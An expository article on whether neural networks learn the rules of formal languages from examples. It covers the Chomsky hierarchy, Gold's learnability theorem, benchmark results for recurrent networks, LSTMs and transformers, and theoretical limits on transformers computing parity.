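# Whether neural networks learn the rules of formal languages and symbolic logic from examples

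## What it means to learn a formal system from examples

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as the binary numerals divisible by three or the arithmetic expressions whose brackets balance. A formal logic adds rules for drawing conclusions and an account of what its formulas mean. Logicians, linguists and computer scientists usually write such rules down first and then study what follows from them. A neural network is instead trained on examples, without being given the rules. It is a function with many adjustable numerical weights, and training changes the weights little by little until the outputs match the examples. Since the early 1990s researchers have asked whether the trained network has learned the rules or only a pattern that agrees with them on the examples. Formal systems suit this question because the right answer is rarely in dispute. For nearly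 every language in these experiments, a short program can decide whether a string of any length belongs.

### Strings, grammars and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, such as 0110, and a language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. The binary strings with an even number of 1s form an infinite language.

A grammar generates a language by rewriting symbols. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2022) gives a small grammar for palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. It starts with the symbol P and at each step replaces P with 0P0, 1P1, 0, 1 or nothing. P can become 0P0, then 01P10, then 01010, but no sequence of replacements yields 01, which is not a palindrome.

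A recogniser works in the opposite direction, taking a string as input and accepting or rejecting it. The simplest kind is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It is defined by its states, its alphabet, a start state, the accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. For the even-number-of-1s language, two states, "even" and "odd", are enough for strings of any length. The machine starts in "even", switches state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts if it finishes in "even". On 0110, its states after each symbol are even, odd, even and even, so it accepts.

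A machine with a fixed number of states can't recognise palindromes of every length. It has to hold the first half of the string to compare it with the second, and the first half can be longer than its states can record. The Chomsky hierarchy, introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky, ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them.

| Class | Memory | Example language |
|---|---|---|
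| Regular | A fixed number of states | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
| Context-free | States and an unlimited stack, with only the top item in reach | Palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | States and a tape of limited length, all of it in reach | A word written twice, such as 011011 |
| Recursively enumerable | States and an unlimited tape (a Turing machine) | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

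Each class contains all the classes above it in the table. The counter languages do not fit into this ranking. A finite automaton with one or more counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero can recognise the strings of n a's followed by n b's, which no plain finite automaton can.

### Rules of inference

A logic needs a language of formulas and at least one rule for deriving some formulas from others. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and "A implies B". The syntax determines which strings are formulas, so it includes "A implies B" but not "implies A B )". The semantics determines when a formula is true. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

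A person can apply modus ponens without knowing what makes a formula true. They only need to find a formula and a second formula that has the first on the left of "implies", then copy what is on the right. A network could therefore make flawless inferences by matching the shapes of formulas, without any internal representation of truth. Programming languages also separate syntax, which determines which programs are well formed, from semantics, which is what the programs do when run.

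### The networks

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. At step t the simplest kind computes

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ encodes the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, and W, U and b are weights. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. On a real computer, with its limited precision, that leaves only finitely many distinguishable hidden states, so the network is in effect a finite automaton. Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, cite a proof that under such limits, and in an idealisation where the weights grow without bound, simple recurrent networks accept exactly the regular languages.

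The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a more durable memory cell, whose content c changes by the rule

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ.

An LSTM's forget gate f and input gate i each take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the cell's old value stays, and the input gate sets how much of a new value c̃, between −1 and 1, is added. The cell's value is unbounded. If both gates are 1 and c̃ is +1 for each a and −1 for each b, the cell acts as a counter that returns to zero after n a's and n b's. Ackerman and Cybenko explain that this places the LSTM among the counter machines, above the simple recurrent network.

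The transformer, the basis of today's language models, processes all positions of a string in parallel. Its input layer turns each symbol into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the position. The results pass through a stack of layers, each of which starts with a step called attention. This step computes a query, a key and a value for every position. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. In transformers that generate text, a mask limits each position's attention to itself and the positions before it.

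The designer of a transformer chooses the number of layers before training, and that number does not grow with the input. A twelve-layer transformer performs twelve rounds of computation in sequence, whether the string has ten symbols or ten thousand. A longer string adds work within each round, but that work can be done in parallel. A recurrent network, by contrast, takes a thousand sequential steps to process a thousand symbols, because each hidden state depends on the previous one. Having fewer sequential steps lets transformers train efficiently on parallel hardware, but it also leads theorists to suspect that they will struggle with tasks that seem to require one long chain of updates.

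Chain of thought is a way around the limit. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each symbol becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of successive computational steps grows with the amount of writing. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) conclude from the theoretical literature in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that writing intermediate steps greatly increases a transformer's power.

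Any of these networks can be made a recogniser by converting the vector at the last position into a probability and counting one half or more as acceptance, as Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) do in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. Other researchers train networks to predict the next symbol or to map one string to another, such as its reverse. Delétang and colleagues chose string-to-string tasks because there is no general way to choose a finite set of strings outside a language that would teach a recogniser enough. Butoi and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy ranks recognisers, so string-to-string experiments relate to a parallel hierarchy of functions that theorists understand less well. The objection is fair, but it affects conclusions about the hierarchy more than conclusions about whether a network has learned to reverse a string.

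### What a network can compute and what training finds

A network's expressivity is what it can compute with some setting of its weights. Proofs that a network can't compute something can be very firm. Butoi and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two regular expressions with repetition operators (a compact notation for regular languages) describe the same language. This problem provably takes exponential time, but a transformer without chain of thought runs in quadratic time, so no choice of weights can solve it. Positive proofs, which show that a network can compute something, need more caution. The classic proofs that recurrent networks can imitate any Turing machine assume unlimited numerical precision and unlimited computing time. For transformers, the results depend on what a proof assumes about attention, positions and precision, and *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding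 Transformers* (2025) calls the picture so far incomplete.

Training may not find suitable weights even where they exist, because gradient descent, the standard method, moves the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the examples and cannot search every setting. A failed run therefore doesn't show that no suitable weights exist, so experimenters train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. The best run is evidence of what the architecture can learn, and the average run is evidence of what it tends to learn.

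The theory also assumes that strings can be any length. If length were capped, every language would be finite, a large enough finite automaton could store all its members, and the hierarchy would collapse. Every working network does have a maximum input length, but Strobl and colleagues argue that the theory is still relevant because the practical maximum keeps rising and some of the predicted failures already appear in strings of fifty symbols or fewer.

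### Why examples never fix the rule

Delétang and colleagues point out that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has infinitely many continuations. The formula 2n gives 10 next, while 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) gives the same first four numbers and then 34. More data would rule out the second formula, but for any finite amount of data, there is another formula that fits it and later differs from 2n.

The same happens with labelled strings. Suppose 11, 0110 and 1001 belong to a language while 1 and 010 do not. The rule could be "an even number of 1s", "even length" or "a palindrome of even length", the last of which does not define a regular language. The string 101 would distinguish the first rule from the other two, and 01 would distinguish the second from the third, but neither string is among the examples. If the intended rule is the first, then length is a statistical shortcut, meaning a feature that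 correlates with the right answer in the data but plays no part in the rule.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the training method and the starting weights. A learner without any bias could not generalise beyond its examples, so the practical question is whether a given network's bias favours the intended rule.

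### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, for some very simple families of languages, even an endless supply of examples does not make up for this. In his setting, a teacher picks a language from a class that the learner knows and presents its strings one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the target if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point.

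Suppose a class of languages contains the finite language Lₖ = {a, aa, …, aᵏ} for every k, and also the infinite language L∞ of all strings of a's. A learner that always guesses the Lₖ whose longest string is the longest seen so far will eventually identify any of the finite languages, but if the target is L∞, it will never stop revising its guess. A learner that switches to L∞ after seeing a hundred different strings fails on L₁₀₀, because every string in L₁₀₀ is also in L∞ and so can't contradict the guess.

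No compromise between the two works either. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the proof for any growing chain of languages together with their union. Name any learner you like, and the teacher can proceed as follows:

1. Present a, again and again, until the learner guesses L₁. If it never does, it has failed on L₁, since a, a, a, … is a complete presentation of that language.
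2. Then present aa, again and again, until the learner guesses L₂. If it never does, it has failed on L₂ for the same reason.
3. Continue with aaa, aaaa and so on.

If the learner stalls at some stage, it fails on the finite language for that stage. If it never stalls, every string of a's eventually appears, so the target is L∞. The learner then fails on L∞ because its guesses move through L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on without settling.

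Without the single infinite language, the cautious learner succeeds, and Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, shows that the same strategy identifies the class of all finite languages. Shafer attributes the failure to over-generalisation, because valid strings can never correct a learner that has settled on a language that is too large. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin gave an exact criterion for when a class can be identified from valid strings. Each language in the class must have a finite "telltale" set of strings that are not all contained in any smaller language in the class, and an algorithm must be able to list these sets. L∞ has no telltale, since any finite set of its strings fits inside some Lₖ. Buttery (2018), in *Formal Models of Language*, observes that every level of the Chomsky hierarchy contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite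 one. No level is therefore identifiable from valid strings alone.

Johnson wrote largely to correct misreadings of this result. It applies to classes of languages, since a learner can identify any single language by always guessing it. It does not depend on the languages being complex, and the ones above are very simple. A preference for simple or small hypotheses does not help either, because the proof covers every learner, whatever its biases. Only a smaller class, a restriction on the presentations or more information would help. Gold's standard is strict in requiring success on every possible presentation, including perverse ones, but lenient in setting no deadline. Johnson concludes that the result has little bearing on how children acquire language, and the same caution applies to a network that is trained on randomly sampled data and only has to approximate the target language.

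Learners can identify more languages when they also see invalid strings labelled as such. Gold called a stream of valid strings a text, and a stream of all strings with labels an informant. According to the abstract of his article in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, even the context-sensitive languages are learnable from an informant, while the regular ones are not learnable from a text. With labels, the family of a-strings is easy to learn. The learner guesses L∞ until it sees a string labelled "not in the language", and from then on guesses the Lₖ whose longest string is the longest valid string seen so far. A network trained as a recogniser on labelled strings learns from an informant, while one trained to predict the next symbol of valid strings has only a text.

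### Generating without identifying

Language models mostly have to produce strings, and for that task the theory is much kinder. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's game but change the goal. After each example the algorithm outputs a string, and it succeeds if from some point on every output is a valid string that the teacher has not yet shown. They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidate languages, provided that all of them are infinite. (The family of a-strings therefore falls outside the theorem, since a finite language runs out of new strings.)

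Generating new strings in a language is easier than identifying the language. Suppose one language contains all strings and another contains only those of even length. A learner that has seen only even-length strings cannot be certain which language they come from, no matter how many it has seen. But it can keep producing new even-length strings without error, because they belong to both languages.

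The same holds for an infinite family in which identification is impossible. The family consists of arithmetic progressions of integers, some of which start at a lowest member while others extend in both directions. By continually revealing lower numbers, a teacher can prevent the learner from ever determining whether there is a lowest one. Generation needs only two examples. After seeing 6 and 10, the learner can generate 14, 18 and 22, because every progression in the family that contains 6 and 10 also contains those numbers.

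A learner that works down an arbitrary list of languages, dropping each one when an example contradicts it, can get stuck on a language that is too large, as the bold learner did. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by using what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step t, their algorithm looks at the first t languages, takes the last critical one and outputs an unseen string from it.

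Only finitely many languages come before the target language, K, on the list. Any of these that does not contain all of K lacks some string in K, and is ruled out once the teacher shows that string. After all of them have been ruled out, K stays critical. By definition, any critical language further down the list is contained in K, so every output from then on is valid, even though the algorithm never identifies K.

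The algorithm gives up breadth to do this, and may generate strings from narrower and narrower parts of K. The definition permits this because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes, the outputs have to belong to the language but need not cover it. No one trains a neural network by going through a list of candidate languages, so the theorem does not explain how language models work. It does show that even an endless stream of valid strings is weak evidence that the system producing it has learned the rule.

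### Tests that separate a rule from a fit

The most common test in machine learning is in-distribution, which means the experimenter draws the test examples in the same way as the training examples. A shortcut that works on the training examples usually works on the test examples too, so a high score is weak evidence that the network has learned the rule. The following tests are harder to pass without learning it.

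- Longer strings. The experimenter trains on strings up to some length and tests beyond it. Correct behaviour there is length generalisation, and a network that has memorised patterns of particular lengths should lose it.
- Deeper nesting. Brackets inside brackets inside brackets call for more memory at each level, so a network can handle long strings and still fail on deep ones.
- Combinations left out of training. The network sees every symbol and every rule, but not certain pairings of them, and the test consists of those pairings.
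- The same problems sampled another way. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, point out that a change in how often one kind of string appears can also change the typical length of the strings, so they fix the exact count of the feature under study when they sample the data. A network with the rule should also keep its accuracy when the test problems come from a different generator.
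- A look inside the network, with controls. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given quantity, such as the state of an automaton, from the network's internal activity. Because a probe can learn the task by itself, they run it on an untrained network too, or alter the internal activity and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

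## Fifteen tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy

Before 2022, researchers who trained networks on formal languages usually tested one architecture on a few languages, and their conditions differed too much for easy comparison. Delétang and colleagues trained five architectures on the same fifteen tasks, with the same procedure, to test whether a task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which networks can learn it. They trained 20,910 models, counting repeats and variants. Researchers still reuse their tasks, code and string lengths in 2026.

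### The tasks and the scoring

In each task, the network reads an input string and must produce the output that a fixed rule assigns to it. Four of the tasks need only a fixed number of states. In Parity Check, the network decides whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of b's. In Even Pairs, it decides whether the pairs ab and ba together occur an even number of times. Each such pair marks a switch from one symbol to the other, so this is true exactly when the first and last symbols match. In Cycle Navigation, the network finds the final position after a series of moves around a ring of five places. The fourth task is arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets.

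Another four tasks need a stack: reversing a string, carrying out push and pop commands, evaluating bracketed arithmetic, and solving a bracketed equation for an unknown. The other seven are context-sensitive and include writing a string twice (Duplicate String), finding a hidden symbol in a string that appears twice (Missing Duplicate), adding and multiplying binary numbers, and sorting a string of digits (Bucket Sort).

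A task's level depends on the machine needed to convert its inputs to outputs. In Reverse String, any string of a's and b's can be an input or an output, and the set of all such strings is regular. The task still needs a stack, because the machine must store the whole input before it can output the last symbol first.

Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Each network trained on 128 million examples, drawn in fresh batches of 128 over a million steps. The network reads the whole input before it answers, then reads a run of blank symbols and gives one output symbol for each. Its score is the percentage of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. The table gives the best score from ten random starts, and 90 or more counts as success.

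| Task | Level | Chance | Recurrent network | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Parity Check | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Cycle Navigation | Regular | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Bracketed arithmetic | Context-free | 20 | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
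| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

The recurrent networks performed much as the hierarchy predicts. The simple recurrent network solved only the four regular tasks. Adding a stack let it solve three of the four context-free tasks as well, and a tape extended this to four of the context-sensitive ones. The LSTM solved the regular tasks and Bucket Sort, which is context-sensitive but needs only five counters, one for each digit. The transformer did not fit the pattern. It solved only Even Pairs and Bucket Sort, which belong to the lowest and highest of the three levels tested.

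The threshold of 90 is lenient for tasks with long outputs, because a network can pass while making mistakes in many of its longer answers. The transformer, for example, passes Bucket Sort with a score of 91.9, which means it gets about one symbol in twelve wrong. Most passing scores are 100, however, and would pass at any threshold.

### How a network uses a stack or a tape

Gradient descent cannot train a network to operate an ordinary stack, because pushing and popping are all-or-nothing actions. A tiny change in the weights either has no effect or switches the action altogether, so training gets no hint about which direction is better. Delétang and colleagues used a design by Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov that blends the actions. At each step, a simple recurrent network, the controller, outputs a vector v of eight numbers to store and three weights that sum to 1, for pushing, popping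 and doing nothing. The new stack is the weighted average of the three stacks that these actions would produce, so its top cell becomes

new top = p(push) · v + p(pop) · second cell + p(nothing) · old top.

The cells below blend in the same way, and the controller reads only the top cell. When one weight is close to 1, the blend behaves like an ordinary stack.

The tape blends five actions in the same way. The controller can write and then move left, move right or stay, or it can jump left or right without writing. A jump covers exactly the length of the input, which helps the network considerably because it can get from one end of a stored string to the other in one step, without having to learn how to locate the other end. The controller also gets extra steps to work on the tape before it has to answer.

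To see what the networks had learned, Delétang and colleagues plotted the action weights at each step on test strings. The stack network used the textbook algorithms for Reverse String and bracketed arithmetic. On Reverse String, it pushed until the first blank symbol, then popped. On bracketed arithmetic, it pushed the running result at each opening bracket, left the stack alone at digits and operators, and popped at each closing bracket. On Parity Check, where a stack is unnecessary, it never pushed anything. The hidden states of the simple recurrent network on that task fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the last symbol read, which makes a finite automaton with two more states than the task needs. The tape network's behaviour on Duplicate String was harder to interpret, though it wrote the input to the tape, copied it there and then read out the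 result.

These plots are better evidence of a learned rule than the scores are. A network that had only fitted patterns in strings of up to 40 symbols would be unlikely to produce the correct sequence of pushes and pops on a string of 100. But the plots show individual runs, and Delétang and colleagues concede that they would have to extract the complete automaton from a network to claim that it works at every length.

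Whether the stack network learned the rule also depended on the length of its training strings. On Reverse String, it failed on longer strings when all its training strings had fewer than ten symbols. Delétang and colleagues suspect that it had in effect memorised a lookup table. There are only 1,022 binary strings of one to nine symbols, but more than two trillion of up to 40, far too many to memorise.

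Networks with suitable memory did not always learn to use it. The tape network's best run on Binary Addition scored 100, but its runs averaged 74.3. The stack network averaged 75.8 on bracketed arithmetic. Replacing its controller with an LSTM, which is more powerful, lowered the best score on that task from 96.1 to 61.0. Delétang and colleagues think the LSTM's ability to count hurts it here, because a controller whose state can grow without limit does not settle into the finite set of states that a stack machine needs.

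*StackTrans* (2025) adds a stack between the layers of a transformer and reports nearly 100% accuracy on most of the context-free tasks, at least 30% better than the standard transformer.

### Why the transformer failed

Delétang and colleagues suggest that the transformer fails on strings longer than any in training because such strings produce position vectors it has never had to handle. On Reverse String, the activity in its first layer looked much the same at 50 symbols as at 40, but completely different at 150. The researchers tried four ways of encoding position, as well as none at all, and every version failed. The recurrent networks avoid this problem because they receive no position numbers. Butoi and colleagues mention later work in which transformers trained with randomised positions did better on the same tasks, which supports the explanation.

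Position vectors can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer without them also failed on Parity Check, where the order of the symbols is irrelevant. Delétang and colleagues found a different cause on Cycle Navigation. Attention weights sum to 1, so the network measured the fraction of moves that went each way, but the task requires the number. One more move changes that fraction by about 1/20 in a string of 20 symbols, but only by about 1/500 in a string of 500. The five possible answers formed clear clusters in the network's activity on short strings, but these clusters overlapped on long ones.

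More layers and more training did not help. The transformer never scored above 61.6 on Reverse String, with between 5 and 25 layers and between 100,000 and 10 million training steps. The experiment is too narrow to support Delétang and colleagues' conclusion that the hierarchy sets a hard limit on what scaling can achieve, because it covers only one kind of position encoding and one way of producing the answer. Their appendix shows that changing how a transformer produces its answer can greatly change its score on a task, even though the task's place in the hierarchy stays the same. When the transformer wrote its output one symbol at a time and read back what it had written, its best score on Duplicate String rose from 52.8 to 100, with an average of 92.7 across runs, while its best score on Bucket Sort fell from 91.9 to 40.4.

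They are more careful in their statement of limitations, where they tie the failures to their own training procedure and say they can't rule out that an architecture would solve some harder task or fail on some easier one.

### Functions or recognisers

Butoi and colleagues (ICLR 2025) object to these string-to-string tasks because the hierarchy ranks recognisers. Delétang and colleagues chose the tasks partly because invalid strings are hard to find, and partly to avoid next-symbol prediction, the usual substitute for recognition. Suppose a network has read the symbol a at the start of a palindrome. If the palindrome has two symbols, the next one is certain to be a. If it has three, a and b are equally likely. The correct probabilities change with the length of the string, so a network that has learned them from short strings can't be right about long ones. A function such as reversal has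 a single correct output at every length. Delétang and colleagues add that a machine for computing functions needs the same kinds of memory as a recogniser, and that for their purposes the two are interchangeable.

This is a reasonable case for the experiment, but most of the theorems are about recognisers, so they don't apply directly to the results. Butoi and colleagues solved this problem by making it practical to train networks to recognise languages. Their benchmark, FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), has 18 languages: seven regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. Many are counterparts of the earlier tasks. Reverse String, for example, becomes Marked Reversal, the language of binary strings followed by # and their reversal, such as 001#100.

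If all the invalid strings were random, a network could reject nearly all of them by counting the #s, without comparing the two halves, because a random string of 0s, 1s and #s almost never contains exactly one #. Butoi and colleagues therefore made half of their invalid strings at random and the other half by editing valid ones. They took a valid string, inserted, replaced or deleted a few symbols (often just one), and checked that the result was no longer in the language. An edit might turn 001#100 into 001#101, which a network can reject only by comparing the halves.

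Each network trained on a fixed set of 10,000 labelled strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. The experiment had two versions, each with a different validation set, a separate set of strings used to decide when to stop training and which saved copy of the network to keep. In one version, the validation strings also had at most 40 symbols, so nothing in the procedure favoured networks that could handle longer ones, and the average score over ten runs reflects the architecture's inductive bias. In the other, they had up to 80 symbols, which helped to select networks that generalise. The best score from 40 runs of this version is a lower-bound estimate of expressivity. The table gives the average score first and the best score second, both as percentages.

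| Language | Level | Transformer | Recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | Regular | 99 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 83 / 100 |
| First (strings that start with 1) | Regular | 98 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Parity | Regular | 56 / 60 | 71 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | Regular | 84 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 90 / 93 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | Context-free | 97 / 99.6 | 90 / 95 | 95 / 100 |
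| Marked Reversal | Context-free | 64 / 87 | 70 / 95 | 74 / 95 |
| Binary Addition | Context-sensitive | 64 / 88 | 74 / 92 | 74 / 92 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 63 / 88 | 84 / 96 | 69 / 83 |

Only Even Pairs and First had perfect runs from all three architectures. Above the regular level, the only perfect score was the LSTM's on Majority. Helping the procedure select for longer strings raised the scores, but the three architectures ranked in the same order in both versions for almost every language.

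A finite automaton could come close to the 95% on Marked Reversal. Edited strings make up roughly a quarter of the test, and only about a fifth of them would still have exactly one # and an odd number of symbols. A recogniser that checked those two features without comparing the halves would therefore be wrong on only about 5% of the strings. The errors that Butoi and colleagues examined also suggest that networks relied on format in other tasks. On Binary Addition, the recurrent network and the LSTM made errors only on strings in the right format with the wrong sum. On Cycle Navigation, all three architectures had trouble with strings that ended in the wrong digit, and neither larger networks nor more training data fixed this.

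### Where the two studies disagree

The transformer failed on Parity in both studies, but the results on Even Pairs reversed. In the earlier study, every run of the simple recurrent network and the LSTM scored 100%, while the transformer averaged 67.7%. In FLaRe, the transformer averaged 99% and the recurrent network 60%. The best run of each architecture succeeded in both studies, so the reversal is in what each architecture tends to learn.

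Recognition itself is probably not the main reason, because Even Pairs has a yes-or-no answer and so was already a classification task in the earlier study. The networks in that study saw 128 million strings rather than 10,000, and they also differed in size and design. The training signal mattered too. Butoi and colleagues gave some networks the additional exercise of identifying which symbols could come next at each point in a valid string. Some runs of the recurrent network reached 100% on Even Pairs with this exercise, but none exceeded 64% without it. On Parity, the recurrent network stayed below 55% when its only feedback was whether each string was valid, although it solved the task perfectly in other runs. No additional exercise helped consistently across languages and architectures.

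The change from functions to recognisers may matter more for Cycle Navigation. The recurrent network and the LSTM solved this task perfectly when they had to output one digit, but in FLaRe they had to check both the format of the whole string and the digit at its end.

### How well the hierarchy predicts learning

The hierarchy is a good guide to what recurrent networks will not learn. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) repeats the fifteen tasks and reports separately on the runs that fitted the training lengths. Of 19 such LSTM runs, 12 also worked on longer strings, all on tasks that a finite automaton can solve. None of the 19 such transformer runs worked on longer strings. The paper also introduces a machine with a new kind of spatial memory, which solved nine of the tasks and was as accurate at 500 symbols as at 41. Of its 30 runs that fitted the training lengths, 27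 generalised. The paper lists five of the nine tasks, including reversal, duplication and binary addition, as unsolved by any LSTM or transformer. This overlooks the transformer that read back its own output, which had a perfect score on Duplicate String.

The hierarchy is a less reliable guide to what a network will learn when the network has enough memory. The tape network failed at multiplication and square roots, which belong to the same level as addition. Delétang and colleagues attribute the failure at multiplication to running time, since the number of steps grows with the square of the input length. Unexpectedly, a network with a more elaborate stack solved Missing Duplicate perfectly, although the task is context-sensitive, and still did so when its stack had only one cell. The researchers conjecture that it packed information into the blended numbers in that cell, which the symbols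 on an automaton's stack do not allow.

Both studies also have only a few hand-picked tasks at each level, so it is hard to separate the effect of the level from the effect of the format or the length of the answer. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues point to newer work that tests whole classes of languages. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) keeps the earlier study's lengths and adapts its code, but trains recognisers and groups languages by the temporal logic needed to define them. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) still uses the hierarchy to test large language models and adds its top level, which both earlier benchmarks leave out.

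Butoi and colleagues find that a language's sensitivity, meaning how readily a change to one symbol changes the answer, is a better predictor of how well transformers learn it than its level in the hierarchy. Parity is highly sensitive because changing any bit changes the answer. In Even Pairs, only the first and last bits matter, and in Majority, a single bit matters only when the count is nearly tied. The transformer learned Majority almost perfectly but did little better than chance on Parity, even though Majority requires more memory.

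## Parity and permutations: keeping track of a state

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The two-state automaton for an even number of 1s solves it at any length if "odd" is made the accepting state. Transformers did badly on this task in both benchmarks, although few of the tasks there need less memory. Parity is the smallest case of state tracking, which means keeping a quantity up to date as new inputs change it. Larger cases include following the pieces in a chess game or the variables in a running program.

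### Why one bit is hard to notice

Changing any single bit of a string changes its parity. A recurrent network can track parity in a string of any length by storing the parity so far in its hidden state and flipping it whenever a 1 arrives. Attention has the same difficulty here as on Cycle Navigation because it computes averages, and flipping one bit changes the fraction of 1s by 1/40 in a 40-bit string but by only 1/500 in a 500-bit string.

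Adding layers does not remove the problem. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that if a transformer's weights are fixed and its operations are smooth, changing one input symbol changes its final vector by at most a constant divided by the string's length n. The constant depends on the weights, so a network with large weights may show the effect only on longer strings, but every such network shows it once the strings are long enough. The network then gives nearly the same output for an odd string and an even string that differ by one bit, and its confidence falls to the level of a guess.

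This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since a network that outputs 0.5001 for odd strings and 0.4999 for even ones still classifies them all correctly. Hahn notes that proving a comparable limit on accuracy would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. The result is stronger for hard attention, an idealisation in which each attention head attends only to the position that matches best. Hahn shows that fixing a small share of the input symbols can capture every head's attention, so that the output depends on a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the input. Flipping one of the ignored bits then changes the parity but not the output. The argument doesn't apply to every two-state language, since a hard-attention transformer can recognise strings that consist only of 1s by detecting whether there is a 0.

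### Weights that work and weights that training finds

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity at every length. Let k be the number of 1s, and let n be the number of positions, including a marker at position 0. The network works as follows:

1. Attention in the first layer weights all positions equally and computes k/n.
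2. The small network after it compares k/n with i/n, which the position encoding supplies, and flags the one position whose number i equals k.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them is positive if the flagged position is odd and negative if it is even.

The string 10110 has three 1s, so the network flags position 3, which is odd, and gives a positive output. For even n the size of the output is only 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant in the weights, so at n = 100 it is at most 0.0002 and the network gives a probability of about 0.50005. It still made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Chiang and Cholak also found that layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, can raise this low confidence. It can magnify the output by any amount if the designer leaves out the small constant that practical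 implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another exact construction, with three layers.

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same layers, heads and position encodings as their construction, then tried many other settings, and none learned parity. To see why, they varied the weight that computes k/n in the working network. The loss swung rapidly up and down as the weight moved away from its correct value, so gradient descent has little chance of finding that value. A weight 1% too large makes a string with a hundred 1s look like one with 101, which reverses the answer, while a weight 2% too large makes it look like one with 102, which restores it.

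Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility extends beyond one construction. Their proof uses average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its value, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. For three bits, parity has average sensitivity 3 because every flip changes its value. The function "does the string start with 1?" has average sensitivity 1. The function "are most of the bits 1s?" has average sensitivity 1.5, since no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111 and two of the three flips change it for each of the other six strings. At 500 bits, the three values are 500, 1 and about 18.

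A transformer can react to every bit of a long string only if large weights or layer normalisation magnify tiny differences, and then small changes to its weights have large effects too. Hahn and Rofin measure this by

sharpness = average of (T′(x) − T(x))²,

where T(x) is the network's output on x, T′(x) is its output after a small random change to the weights, and the average runs over strings and changes. With outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that as strings get longer, the sharpness of a sufficiently wide network is at least about its average sensitivity divided by n, however small the change to the weights. For parity that ratio is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. A transformer that computed parity perfectly at all lengths would therefore fail on long enough strings after the slightest disturbance. For the other two functions the ratio shrinks towards zero, so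 the theorem predicts no difficulty.

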